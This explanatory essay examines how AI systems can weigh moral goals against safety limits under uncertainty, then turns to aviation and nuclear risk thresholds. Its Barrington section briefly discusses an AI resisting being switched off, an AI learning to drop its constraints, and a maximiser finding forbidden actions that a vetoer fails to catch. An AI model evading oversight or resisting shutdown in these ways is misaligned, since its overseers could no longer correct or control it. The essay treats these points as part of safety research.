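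An uncertain AI still needs a rule for acting. Eckersley suggests that it take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise ask a human. With a margin of 20 percentage points, the hospital program would ask a doctor if it gave Anna a 55% chance of being the right choice and Ben 45%. The doctor would face the same conflict of values, but patients could at least ask her to explain her decision. The AI could also choose at random, look for a clearly better option, or do nothing, which would leave the bed empty. Eckersley finds none of these ideal.

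### The optimiser's curse

Even an AI with the right moral theory can only estimate what its actions will achieve. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who always picks the option with the highest estimate will, on average, get a worse result than estimated. This happens even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero, because an option is more likely to rank first when its value has been overestimated.

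Suppose an AI estimates the value of ten options that are all truly worth 0, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 1.54 on average. The figure is 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, about 2 for 30. If the hospital program compared ten patients who would benefit equally, and its errors had a standard deviation of 3 life-years, it would overestimate the top-ranked patient's benefit by about 4.6 life-years on average.

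Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let c be the chosen option and b the one that is truly best, with estimates V and true values μ. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so V_c ≥ V_b, and its true value cannot exceed that of the best option, so μ_c ≤ μ_b. Therefore

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b

The right-hand side is the error for one fixed option, and this error averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the overestimate for the chosen option, therefore cannot average below zero.

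In the example with ten equal options, the choice itself does no harm because the others would have been just as good. The curse matters more if an AI may break a safety rule whenever the expected gain is large enough. Suppose it can break the rule in ten ways, each with a true value of 0, and will do so for any estimated gain above 1. With the same errors as before, a single option would exceed that threshold by luck 16% of the time, but at least one of the ten would exceed it 82% of the time. The more options an AI searches through, the more often estimation errors will make breaking a rule look worthwhile.

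The overestimate is smaller when the options differ in true value. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, Smith and Winkler (2007) report an average of 0.54, correcting an earlier figure of 0.22 that came from a simulation error. The overestimate is also smaller when the estimates share an error. If the hospital program overestimates every patient's benefit by the same amount, the ranking does not change.

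Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a view of how large such values usually are, and to trust the less precise estimates less. Suppose the benefits of treatments usually average 0 with a standard deviation of 5. One treatment has an estimated benefit of 10 and an error with a standard deviation of 10, while another has an estimate of 6 and an error of 2. If all the distributions are normal, the adjusted estimates are

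10 × 5² / (5² + 10²) = 2

6 × 5² / (5² + 2²) ≈ 5.2

The AI should now choose the second treatment. If the prior is right, the chosen option no longer turns out worse than estimated on average. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to find the right probabilities, and an AI facing a new kind of decision may have no records to base them on.

A designer can also re-estimate the value of the chosen option with new, independent data, because the errors in that data did not affect the choice. The model used to choose an option should not also be used to evaluate it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which every policy has a true value of zero, but a model used both to choose and to evaluate a policy predicts a gain.

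### A robot that learns moral reasons

Lisa Dargasz built a prototype moral agent for her 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The agent uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. To avoid committing the agent to one moral theory, she had it learn individual moral reasons and rank them.

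In her simulation, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the river and cannot get out by themselves, and the robot may knock someone in if it collides with them on the bridge. The hard case is when one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge in the robot's way. If a fixed safety constraint forbids the robot from ever pushing anyone, it has to wait, even if the first person drowns. Adding a constraint that nobody may drown does not solve this, because it could leave the robot with no permitted action.

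Dargasz's agent stores its reasons as rules. One rule gives it a duty to rescue if someone is in the water, and another gives it a duty not to push if someone is on the bridge. At each step, the agent checks which duties apply and whether one action can fulfil them all. If not, it follows the higher-ranked rule, or picks one at random if it has not yet learned a ranking. When it has a duty to rescue, a neural network trained for rescues takes over. When its only duty is not to push, it continues with the delivery, but a filter blocks any move predicted to push someone in.

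The agent starts without any rules and learns them from a "moral judge", as *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed. When the agent does something impermissible, the judge names the duty the agent should have fulfilled and the reason for it. The agent adds a rule linking the reason to the duty, if it doesn't already have one, and ranks it above the rules it had followed. Humans could act as judges, since people naturally correct each other this way, although their feedback might be inconsistent. In the experiments, the judge was a program with fixed rules, and it taught the agent to put rescue first.

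Someone fell into the water in 631 of 1,000 test runs, and the agent carried out a rescue every time. It pushed someone off the bridge 44 times, which matches the number of runs in which its duties conflicted. Dargasz then started 1,000 runs in the hard case. A collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person in, and anyone in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each time step. The agent pushed someone in 456 times and completed the rescue in 761 runs. When she raised the chance of drowning to 30%, it completed only 413 rescues. Its choice stayed the same because its rules do not account for probabilities.

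She also trained a rival agent that maximised a weighted sum of rewards for delivering the package, rescuing people and not pushing anyone. This sum is closer to the formula for the good-outcome target. In the first simulation, the rival never pushed anyone, and it carried out a rescue in all 874 runs in which someone fell in. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where a person would fall in, and went there beforehand.

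A real robot would not have this information, so Dargasz regards the rival's success as overfitting, which means learning details of the training environment that do not hold elsewhere. In another test, she trained a rival on a map where a person blocked the left of two bridges, and it delivered every package without pushing anyone. When the person blocked the right bridge instead, it made only 477 deliveries in 1,000 runs and pushed people 195 times. The rival's method was also slow, because the designer first has to calculate how much weight the moral rewards need. On a nine-by-nine map with four people moving around, this calculation exceeded her two-hour limit.

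The rival did better when its model of consequences was accurate, but badly when the model was wrong. Dargasz's agent depended less on such a model, but it could not identify when waiting was better. Its behaviour also depends on who does the judging. She suggests involving ethicists, and warns that relying on public opinion would make the agent's morality depend on whatever views are popular.

### The harm of not acting

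The good-outcome target has a clear advantage in cases like the one on the bridge. Suppose pushing past the person would cause 0.15 deaths on average. The swimmer might drown if the robot waits, so waiting would cause an average of 0.1 deaths if the river is calm and 0.3 if it is rough. A robot that must never push anyone waits in both cases, and Dargasz's agent pushes past in both. A robot with a good-outcome target and accurate estimates waits when the river is calm and pushes past when it is rough. If each case happens once, the expected total is 0.4 deaths for the first robot, 0.3 for the second and 0.25 for the third.

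A designer with a bounded-loss target can count drownings as losses, just like delays to ambulances, but has to think of both in advance. The good-outcome formula includes waiting among the actions to compare, so the consequences of waiting count in the same way as those of pushing, as long as the measure of value covers them.

Some duties are also hard to express as a limit. If the person in the river is stuck but in no danger, the robot should help eventually, but there is no moment at which it has definitely failed to help. Dargasz points out that safety constraints alone cannot enforce such a duty. The designer could set a deadline, but any deadline would be somewhat arbitrary. With a good-outcome target, the robot would count each extra minute the person spends in the water as a small harm and weigh it against the delay to the package.

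## Which target should prevail when the two conflict?

Suppose software controls how much water a dam holds back in the flood season. Policy A holds back a lot. It would save 30 people a year from drowning downstream, but each year it has a 1% chance of breaking the dam and killing 1,000 people. Policy B holds back less. It would save 12 people a year, with a 0.001% chance of breaking the dam. After subtracting the expected deaths, the average numbers of lives saved each year are

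A: 30 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 20

B: 12 − 0.00001 × 1,000 = 11.99

An operator with a good-outcome target chooses A. An operator with a bounded-loss target might set a chance constraint that caps the probability of a collapse at 0.1% a year, and would then have to choose B.

If the estimates are right, the cap costs about eight lives a year on average. In return, it protects people against mistakes in the estimates. A is better than B only while its risk, p, satisfies

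30 − 1,000p > 11.99

so its advantage disappears at a risk of about 1.8%. If the true risk is 5%, A kills 20 more people a year than it saves, on average. An engineer could easily mistake 2% for 1% when the dam has never broken. By contrast, a policy that saved 30 people and only just met the cap would still beat B unless its true risk was 18 times the estimate. The cap therefore leaves a wide margin for error, but it doesn't help if the engineer puts a 5% risk at 0.05%.

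A good-outcome target also accounts for uncertainty about the risk itself. If the operator thinks there is a 25% chance that A's true risk is 5% rather than 1%, the average risk is 2%, and B has the higher expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a similar case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. The first will relieve it. One of the other two will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. The first drug is the sensible choice and has the highest expected value, even though she knows it is not the best of the three.

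The case for a cap is strongest when the operator does not know how unreliable the estimates are. The optimiser's curse makes this worse, because an operator who picks the option that looks best will tend to pick one whose risks are underestimated.

### Four reasons for putting safety first

D'Alessandro argues that safety should come first when a conflict involves a large enough risk of catastrophe, such as human extinction or suffering on a vast scale.

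One reason for a cap is that people can usually reverse a safety measure, but not an extinction. They should therefore favour safety at least until they have removed as much doubt as possible about whether an AI follows the right moral principles. The dam example shows how much permanence can matter. If nobody would rebuild the dam after a collapse, A would save an average of about 1,730 lives over 200 years, after subtracting deaths, and B about 2,400, because A would probably have destroyed the dam long before the end. But this is an expected-value calculation, so an operator with a good-outcome target who planned for 200 years would also choose B, although A stays ahead for roughly the first 110 years. Permanence is a separate reason for a cap only if nobody can estimate the long-term effects well.

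D'Alessandro also argues that the morally best action may not be the best one overall. In an example he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pleasure is the only thing of moral value, and a powerful AI could turn all human matter into whatever produces the most pleasure. Bostrom would set aside a small corner of the universe for humans, even if that reduced the total value. D'Alessandro suggests that people might have non-moral reasons to prevent extinction, such as their long-term plans or the value of many forms of life and thought. But a critic could reply that these things have moral value too, and that a good-outcome target should have included them.

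His third reason is that there may be no true moral principles for an AI to follow. Moral rules might then be no more binding than strong social conventions, while people would still have self-interested reasons to protect their future. This gives safety some extra weight, but it does not show how much. Someone who doubts that moral reasons are objective may also doubt that self-interested reasons are, and may want an AI to follow human values anyway.

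The last reason comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined wise and fair-minded aliens concluding that this part of the universe would be better without humans. Williams thought humans would be right to resist, out of something like loyalty to their own species. D'Alessandro thinks this view is plausible enough to deserve some weight.

The last three reasons make little difference in the dam case. Both policies risk human lives, so loyalty to humanity and an interest in survival favour neither. Even the first reason applies to both sides, since the deaths of the 18 people a year whom A would save and B would not are also permanent. These reasons are much better suited to an AI that might end or take over human civilisation than to software that runs a dam or a hospital ward.

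D'Alessandro does not claim that safety always outweighs morality. An AI that kills ten people to perfect a technology that would greatly improve human life is unsafe by many standards, but he does not rule out building it. He also accepts that training an AI to be moral could make it safe, and he would be surprised if every plausible set of moral rules put human survival at risk.

### Absolute constraints

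In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes the stricter limit of training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts no matter how much good they might do. Some moral philosophers defend such constraints as part of ethics, but Barrington argues for them on grounds of safety.

His main point is that if an AI tries to do something terrible, the reason is probably faulty training. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that people would, on reflection, want it to kill millions of innocent people, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that faulty training would make it try to. If it does try, faulty training is about 1,000 times as likely to be the reason as people's considered wishes. A ban on mass killing would therefore almost always improve its behaviour. This reasoning supports bans only on acts that people would almost never want, so it doesn't support a ban on policy A, which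 a well-designed system could easily choose.

Barrington gives three further advantages:

- An AI that maximises wellbeing might want to replace humans with beings that turn resources into happiness more efficiently. Its designers could train it to believe that humans are worth more, but it might discover that this is false, or draw other harmful conclusions from it. An AI with a duty not to replace humans needs no false belief.
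- A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions that are not the best, and some of these would be disastrous even once. A constraint stops it from trying them, and little is lost because they are very unlikely to be worth doing.
- An AI that maximises expected value will let people switch it off only if its designers balance its values so that it doesn't care whether they do. This balance is very hard to achieve. An AI with constraints could prefer to stay on but still have a duty not to interfere.

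This depends on how well the designers word the constraints. Barrington warns that an AI forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they kill themselves.

The constraints also need a rule for risk, since even a drive to the supermarket could kill someone. Barrington's AI calculates each act's expected violation of its duties and rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number n. It then picks the act with the smallest rounded violation, breaking ties by highest expected value. Suppose each person killed counts as 1, and n is 1. Policy A has an expected violation of 10, which stays at 10. Policy B has one of 0.01, which rounds to 0, so the AI chooses B.

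Barrington prefers this rounding to a rule that ignores all small probabilities. Such a rule would treat a one in a billion chance of killing one person the same as a one in a billion chance of killing a billion people. Rounding the expected deaths gives 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Critics could say that an AI with such constraints is irrational because it breaks the sure-thing principle, which holds that if an act is right whether or not some fact is true, it is also right for someone who does not know the fact. In Barrington's own example, Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, many other people will die unless he pulls the trigger. If an empty one is next, pulling the trigger only frightens Amber. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He should not pull the trigger if he knows the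 next chamber is loaded, because killing her would break his duty, or if he knows it is empty, because he would frighten her for nothing. But if he doesn't know which it is, and a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, he should pull the trigger.

The usual objection to breaking such principles is that someone can lead the agent through a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Barrington replies that this only shows the agent gets a less valuable outcome. An agent with absolute duties does not judge acts by outcomes alone, so giving up value to keep a duty is not a loss by its own standards.

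This reply explains why the AI may refuse to kill for a greater good, but Ronnie's case raises another problem. Suppose 1,000 other people will die unless he pulls the trigger. If he pulls without looking, the expected number of deaths is 0.01. If he could check the chamber first, he would refuse to pull when it was loaded, and the expected number would be 10. An AI with this rule would sometimes have a reason not to find out whether an act is dangerous, which is undesirable in a safety system.

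A second objection is that an advanced AI would learn to drop its constraints because they reduce its reward. Barrington thinks training can prevent this. Developers could punish an AI for prescribing a headache pill that has a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient survives. Or they could train a maximiser that proposes actions and a vetoer that blocks those with unacceptable risks. The maximiser would learn that proposing forbidden actions doesn't increase its reward.

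A maximiser could learn which forbidden actions the vetoer fails to recognise. If the vetoer misses 1 in 1,000 forbidden actions at random, a maximiser that proposes 1,000 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Barrington accepts that a system will look for loopholes in its duties, and that these methods bring technical problems that ordinary training does not.

### Prohibitions under risk

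A designer might hope to meet both targets by telling an AI to do what is morally best unless it would break a safety rule. But the designer must also decide how to treat acts that only might break the rule. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers. The rule could forbid any act that has some chance of breaking it, which would leave the system unable to do anything. It could forbid only acts that are certain to break it, but then it would almost never apply. Or it could forbid acts whose chance of breaking it exceeds a cutoff somewhere between 0 and 100%.

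A cutoff alone cannot rank two forbidden acts. Suppose a jammed gate at the dam leaves only two options, policy A and a policy C that has a 5% chance of killing 1,000 people. Both exceed the 0.1% cap, so the cap gives no reason to choose A. Lee-Stronach proves a general version of this in *Morality, Uncertainty*. A theory that judges each act only by whether its own risk exceeds a fixed limit cannot always require the less wrongful of two otherwise equally good acts.

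A cutoff also needs a justification. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney asks why a 27% risk of breaking a promise should be permissible and a 28% risk forbidden. His answer uses stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. In his example, someone has a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. The possible outcomes, from best to worst, are keeping a promise, going to the game when there was no promise, painting when there was no promise, and breaking a promise. Painting dominates going to the game when the probability of a promise is at least 50%, but not below that.

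This gives a cutoff that nobody has to pick, but it is very lenient. A judge could convict someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney therefore treats it as a minimum standard that other principles may make stricter.

Risks also add up. Three independent acts that each have a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe all meet a 0.1% cap, but their combined risk is

1 − 0.9995³ ≈ 0.15%

Smith and Jackson raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), using a case that Tarsney retells. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a bystander can stop them only by shooting them. She may kill a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and she does not know whether the skiers realise what they are doing. Suppose her limit is a 5% risk of killing an innocent person, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent.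 She may shoot either one, but not both, because there is a 7.8% chance that at least one of them is innocent.

One solution is to count earlier risks towards the limit. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once an agent has taken some risk. Huemer objects that this would make criminal courts impossible in a large society. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit, they would exceed the limit after enough trials. If each juror had a separate limit, one jury might convict at 95% certainty while another needed 99%, because of their members' past cases.

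Another solution, which Tarsney tentatively favours, is to consider each choice separately. The bystander may then shoot both skiers, since she makes two choices. Oddly, if her only options are to hit both with a single bullet or leave both alone, she makes one choice, with a risk of 7.8%, and must let 20 people die.

This conflict arises in practice when a developer makes a single decision to release software that then makes millions of decisions. If each of those has a one in a million chance of killing someone, every decision meets a 0.1% cap on the risk of death, but the software is almost certain to kill someone within 10 million decisions. The same cap applied to the release as a whole would forbid it. The developer has to specify whether the cap applies to each decision or to the release, and over what period.

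Tarsney counts Aboodi, Borer and Enoch among the philosophers who have defended cutoffs against Smith and Jackson. One defence applies the limit to the risk each individual faces. The bystander may then shoot both skiers, since neither has more than a 4% chance of being an innocent victim. Huemer tests this kind of limit with the case of a soldier who could end a war in three ways, each of which would save far more people than it killed. He could shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He could bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that they are all civilians and a 90% chance that they are all enemy fighters. Or he could let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. A limit of 10% per person forbids only the first option.

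The example is extreme, but the same can happen with ordinary products. A device with 10 million users could kill 1,000 of them every year and still expose each user to an annual risk of only 0.01%. An individual limit ensures that nobody bears too much risk, but it does not limit the total harm.

Huemer proposes giving up absolute priority. If breaking a rule for certain has a large but finite weight W, a probability p of breaking it has weight p × W. This weighting ranks every act and adds up correctly over many choices. But it also means that a large enough benefit can justify breaking any rule.

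Other philosophers have tried to keep the priority. Lazar and Lee-Stronach argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) that ordinary expected utility theory can accommodate it. In his later article, Lee-Stronach identifies two rules that rank acts consistently. The first compares acts by how right they are and considers their benefits only to break ties, so the smallest difference in the risk of doing wrong outweighs any benefit.

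The second rule limits how much benefits can count in total. Suppose killing someone counts as −100, and benefits can never add up to more than 10, however many people they help. An act that is certain to kill someone is then always wrong. A 1% risk of killing someone counts as −1, so a moderate benefit can justify it, but no benefit can justify a risk above 10%. The limit works like a cutoff, but the rule can still rank two forbidden acts. The limit is hard to justify, because a benefit to one person does not seem to matter less when others benefit too. Lee-Stronach answers that doing good may lose some or all of its moral value when it depends on a wrong.

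Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) keeps the first rule but lets the agent ignore negligible risks. Whether a risk is negligible can then depend on how the agent counts outcomes. Suppose the agent may ignore risks below one in 5 million, and a friend with a headache needs a painkiller from a pile of 10 million pills, ten of which are poisoned. The risk of death is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if the agent counts each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a risk of one in 10 million, and the agent may ignore them all. Barrington's thesis, *Deontological decision theory* (2022), lists this kind of problem as "partition sensitivity".

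Smith's solution is to ignore a risk only if the outcome would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver needs one, such as a brake failure, but picking a poisoned pill at random does not, however few pills are poisoned. The agent can therefore no longer dismiss a danger by dividing it up. But this rule would be hard to apply to a system with a known rate of random errors. One more error needs no special explanation, so the agent could never ignore the risk of a fatal one, even at one in a billion.

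### Accepting some misalignment

An AI that reliably shared human values would handle risk as people want, so engineers could avoid many of these problems. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* that such an AI is impossible. They discuss robots that keep learning new skills once in use, and leave systems based on language models for later work.

One argument that full alignment is impossible rests on four obstacles to giving a robot a set of values. Whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone. A short list is vague, and a long one contains conflicts. Values change over time. Engineers may also fail to build in all the exceptions and background assumptions. These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but they do not quite prove that full alignment is impossible in theory. That depends on what "full" means. If it means that everyone approves of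 everything the robot does, disagreement among people is enough to rule it out.

van Lier and colleagues therefore ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable. They compare it to a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer keeps the equipment low and the ground soft. Misalignment is acceptable if its residual risk meets three conditions:

- It is limited. Likelihood and severity matter, but so do the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the harm can be undone, and whether small risks add up. A frequent failure may be tolerable if it is easy to repair, while a low probability doesn't make a catastrophe acceptable.
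- It is justified. The people who decide must be able to defend the risk in public, including who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation.
- The assessment is open to revision. Playground equipment that was once safe can burn children when summers get hotter.

In practice, they would introduce robots in stages. Developers first test what a robot can do and make its appearance match its abilities. A group of experts then decides where people may use it. The robot then learns under supervision in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, which settles what it may learn later. It may enter people's homes only after that. The people in charge can change or stop the process at each stage.

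The condition that a risk must be justified reintroduces moral judgement. Suppose the people who would drown if the dam broke live in a poor town just below it, while the people it protects from floods live further downstream. The 0.1% cap does not settle whether the town may be exposed to even policy B's risk for the benefit of others, or whether its residents should have a say or receive compensation. Van Lier and colleagues stress that people's acceptance of a technology does not make its risks ethically acceptable, because they may lack information or alternatives.

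A bounded-loss target still requires moral judgement, but it changes who makes that judgement and when. People decide in advance which losses count and how much risk is fair, and the system only has to stay within the limit. With a good-outcome target, the system makes some of these judgements in each new case. A bounded-loss target is easier to check and correct because people can publicly dispute a written limit. But the framework doesn't determine how much risk is justified, and two groups of experts could follow all its stages and reach opposite decisions.

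### Ways to combine the targets

Designers do not have to choose one target for everything. The table applies five rules to the dam. In the first case, the operator can choose A or B, or leave the gates open, which saves nobody and has no risk. In the second, the jammed gate leaves only A and C. Policy C would save 40 people but has a 5% chance of killing 1,000, so on average it kills 10 more people than it saves.

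| Rule | A, B or open gates | A or C only |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | A | A |
| Highest expected value under a 0.1% cap | B | No answer |
| Lowest risk first, then most lives saved | Open gates | A |
| Barrington's rounding, to the nearest whole death | B | A |
| Highest expected value, with deaths from a collapse counted twice | B | A |

The third rule is too cautious for most uses, because avoiding a 0.001% risk means losing all 12 lives that B would save. Like the ban that made the delivery robot let a swimmer drown, it limits the harm the system causes but not the harm it fails to prevent.

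Counting some deaths twice follows Huemer's idea of a finite weight. Any weight above about 1.8 makes B the better choice. This rule always gives an answer, but it does not cap the risk. If A saved 100 people instead of 30, the operator would choose A again, with the same 1% chance of a collapse.

The second rule, optimising inside a loss limit, is easy to explain and to check. It needs a fallback for cases in which every option breaks the limit, such as choosing the one with the lowest expected harm. It also needs a limit for the whole period of use, so that many small risks can't add up unnoticed. With a 0.1% chance of breaking each year, the dam would have about a 5% chance of breaking within 50 years.

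A strict limit should take priority when the worst loss is catastrophic and permanent and nobody has good data on its probability. It is less useful for small, frequent failures that people can repair, because the operator soon has enough records to correct the probability estimates, and the limit may do more harm than good.

The eight lives lost each year under the cap are also a reason to seek better information. Suppose A's 1% risk comes entirely from the chance that the dam has a hidden crack, and A would certainly break a cracked dam. An inspection would let the operator choose A if the dam is sound and B if it isn't. That would save nearly 30 lives in the first year on average, without exceeding the cap.

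## How did established industries put a number on acceptable risk?

Aircraft makers, nuclear operators and railways have to meet real limits on risk, unlike the invented 0.1% cap on a dam collapse. Regulators derived some of these limits from past accidents and others from the risks people already ran at work, on the road or at home. The unit matters as much as the number, since "1 in 10,000 a year" can mean the chance that one person dies or the chance that one reactor is wrecked.

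### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours

Designers of large passenger aircraft must show that each catastrophic system failure has an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight-hour. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces the figure to the supersonic airliner Concorde.

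In the 1960s, the British officials who wrote Concorde's safety standard put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of these. A new design should therefore have fewer than one severe accident from system faults per 10 million flight-hours.

To check this total, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft together, which proved impractical. The officials instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all braking, whichever faults lead to it. The limit for each one is

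10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

All three inputs are round numbers. *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance with the same derivation, calls the assumption of 100 failure conditions arbitrary. An aircraft with 300 of them, all at the limit, would have three times the intended total risk. The accident rate is also out of date. If severe accidents now happened once per 10 million hours, the same reasoning would give a limit of one per 10 billion hours. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because it considers the safety record of aircraft in service acceptable.

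The limit applies to each failure condition, not to a whole aircraft or fleet. Suppose 1,000 airliners of one model each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A single failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. With 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophic accidents is nine. The FAA stresses that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

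Less severe failures may happen more often. Each step up in severity cuts the permitted rate by a factor of 100.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
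| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths | About 1 in 1 billion |

An hourly average can understate a danger that exists only at one stage of a flight. Suppose a fault in an automatic landing system has a 5 in a billion chance of causing a crash on each landing. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, the risk would be 0.5 in a billion per hour, and the system would pass. The FAA tells engineers to calculate such risks per flight and treat the result as if the flight lasted one hour, so the system would not pass.

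Meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is not enough to satisfy the binding rule, which the FAA revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The rule requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and the figure comes from the guidance, as one piece of evidence for that. The rule also prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. An engineer who calculates that one bolt will break once in 100 billion hours therefore generally can't rely on that calculation, and has to add a second bolt or some other protection.

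A further requirement covers faults that nobody notices until a second fault makes them dangerous. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a hidden fault develops at a rate of four per million hours, and the aircraft can fly for 1,000 hours before anyone finds it. By then there is a 0.4% chance that the fault is present. A second fault, with a 1 in 4 million chance of occurring on a flight of 2.5 hours, would then be catastrophic. The chance of both is

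0.004 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹ per flight

The combination is rare enough, but the design still fails because the hidden fault's probability exceeds the 0.1% limit. Checking for the fault every 250 hours would bring that probability within the limit.

The numbers do not cover everything that can bring down an aircraft. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on pilots' mistakes. It also accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex computer system, so it relies on a development process that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences get worse. For flight software, "one in a billion" is therefore more a standard for how carefully engineers must work than a measured failure rate.

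### Britain's tolerability bands

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), first published in 1988, which divides risks into three bands. A risk above the upper limit is intolerable in any ordinary circumstances. A risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable, and the regulator need not ask for improvements. A risk between the two limits is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

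"Tolerable" is weaker than "acceptable" here. People take an acceptable risk more or less as it is, but they put up with a tolerable one for the sake of some benefit and expect the operator to keep it under review and reduce it where possible.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) based its upper limit on workers' risk of death on the risks of existing jobs. A yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, exceeded it. For the public, HSE thought it clear that the limit should be at least ten times lower, which gives 1 in 10,000. This happened to equal the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE did not explain why it chose a factor of ten.

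The lower limit is 1 in a million a year, about the risk of being electrocuted at home. HSE reasoned that a risk this small adds very little to the ordinary dangers of life, and that people don't change their behaviour to avoid it. A British man of 40 then had about a 1 in 600 chance of dying within a year, so an extra 1 in a million would have raised that chance by 0.06%.

These limits are all per person. The 1 in 10,000 limit covers the risk to any member of the public from any single large plant, so someone who lives near three such plants could face a risk of 3 in 10,000 without any operator breaking the limit.

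US nuclear regulators use the same two numbers as the British, but for reactor accidents rather than deaths, so the two standards are not equivalent. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) reports that operators must keep the risk of damage to the reactor core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the risk of a large release of radioactivity below 1 in a million per reactor-year. A country with 50 reactors at the first limit should expect one damaged core every 200 years, but the accident might kill nobody if the radioactivity stays inside the building.

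A limit on each person's risk does not control how many people die at once. For large accidents, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) compared nuclear accidents with other disasters. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the yearly chance of a freak tide flooding over it below 1 in 1,000. Safety improvements at the industrial sites on Canvey Island had cut the yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 was the highest yearly chance of a major disaster that society would tolerate when it had little choice, and that society might well demand a lower chance for nuclear power, which it could decide not to build.

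Britain's present nuclear regulator is stricter. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, keeps the limits per person and adds two limits on the chance of an accident that would kill 100 or more people through radiation. The upper limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for each site, and the lower is 1 in 10 million. Twenty sites at the upper limit would together have a 1 in 5,000 chance of such an accident each year, which matches the Canvey figure, although that figure was for a larger disaster.

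HSE also adopted a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year per person for new nuclear power stations. Michael Barnes, the inspector at a later inquiry, had proposed this figure as the limit. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large plants in every industry, but agreed to the stricter figure for new stations because designers could broadly achieve it. These numbers therefore depend on what engineers can build as well as what people will tolerate.

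HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* soon extended the bands beyond nuclear power to other industries, after a consultation with more than 150 responses. None of the responses identified an area where the figures would cause difficulties.

### How ALARP works

Between the two limits, the operator has to compare the cost of each possible safety measure with the risk it would remove. The operator must pay for the measure unless the cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, a phrase Parliament has never defined. The leading case, according to HSE, is *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road.

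Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. A new safety system would cost £2 million and halve the risk for 20 years. Without it, the expected number of deaths is

1,000 × 0.0001 × 20 = 2

With it, the number is 1, so the system prevents one death on average, at a cost of £2 million.

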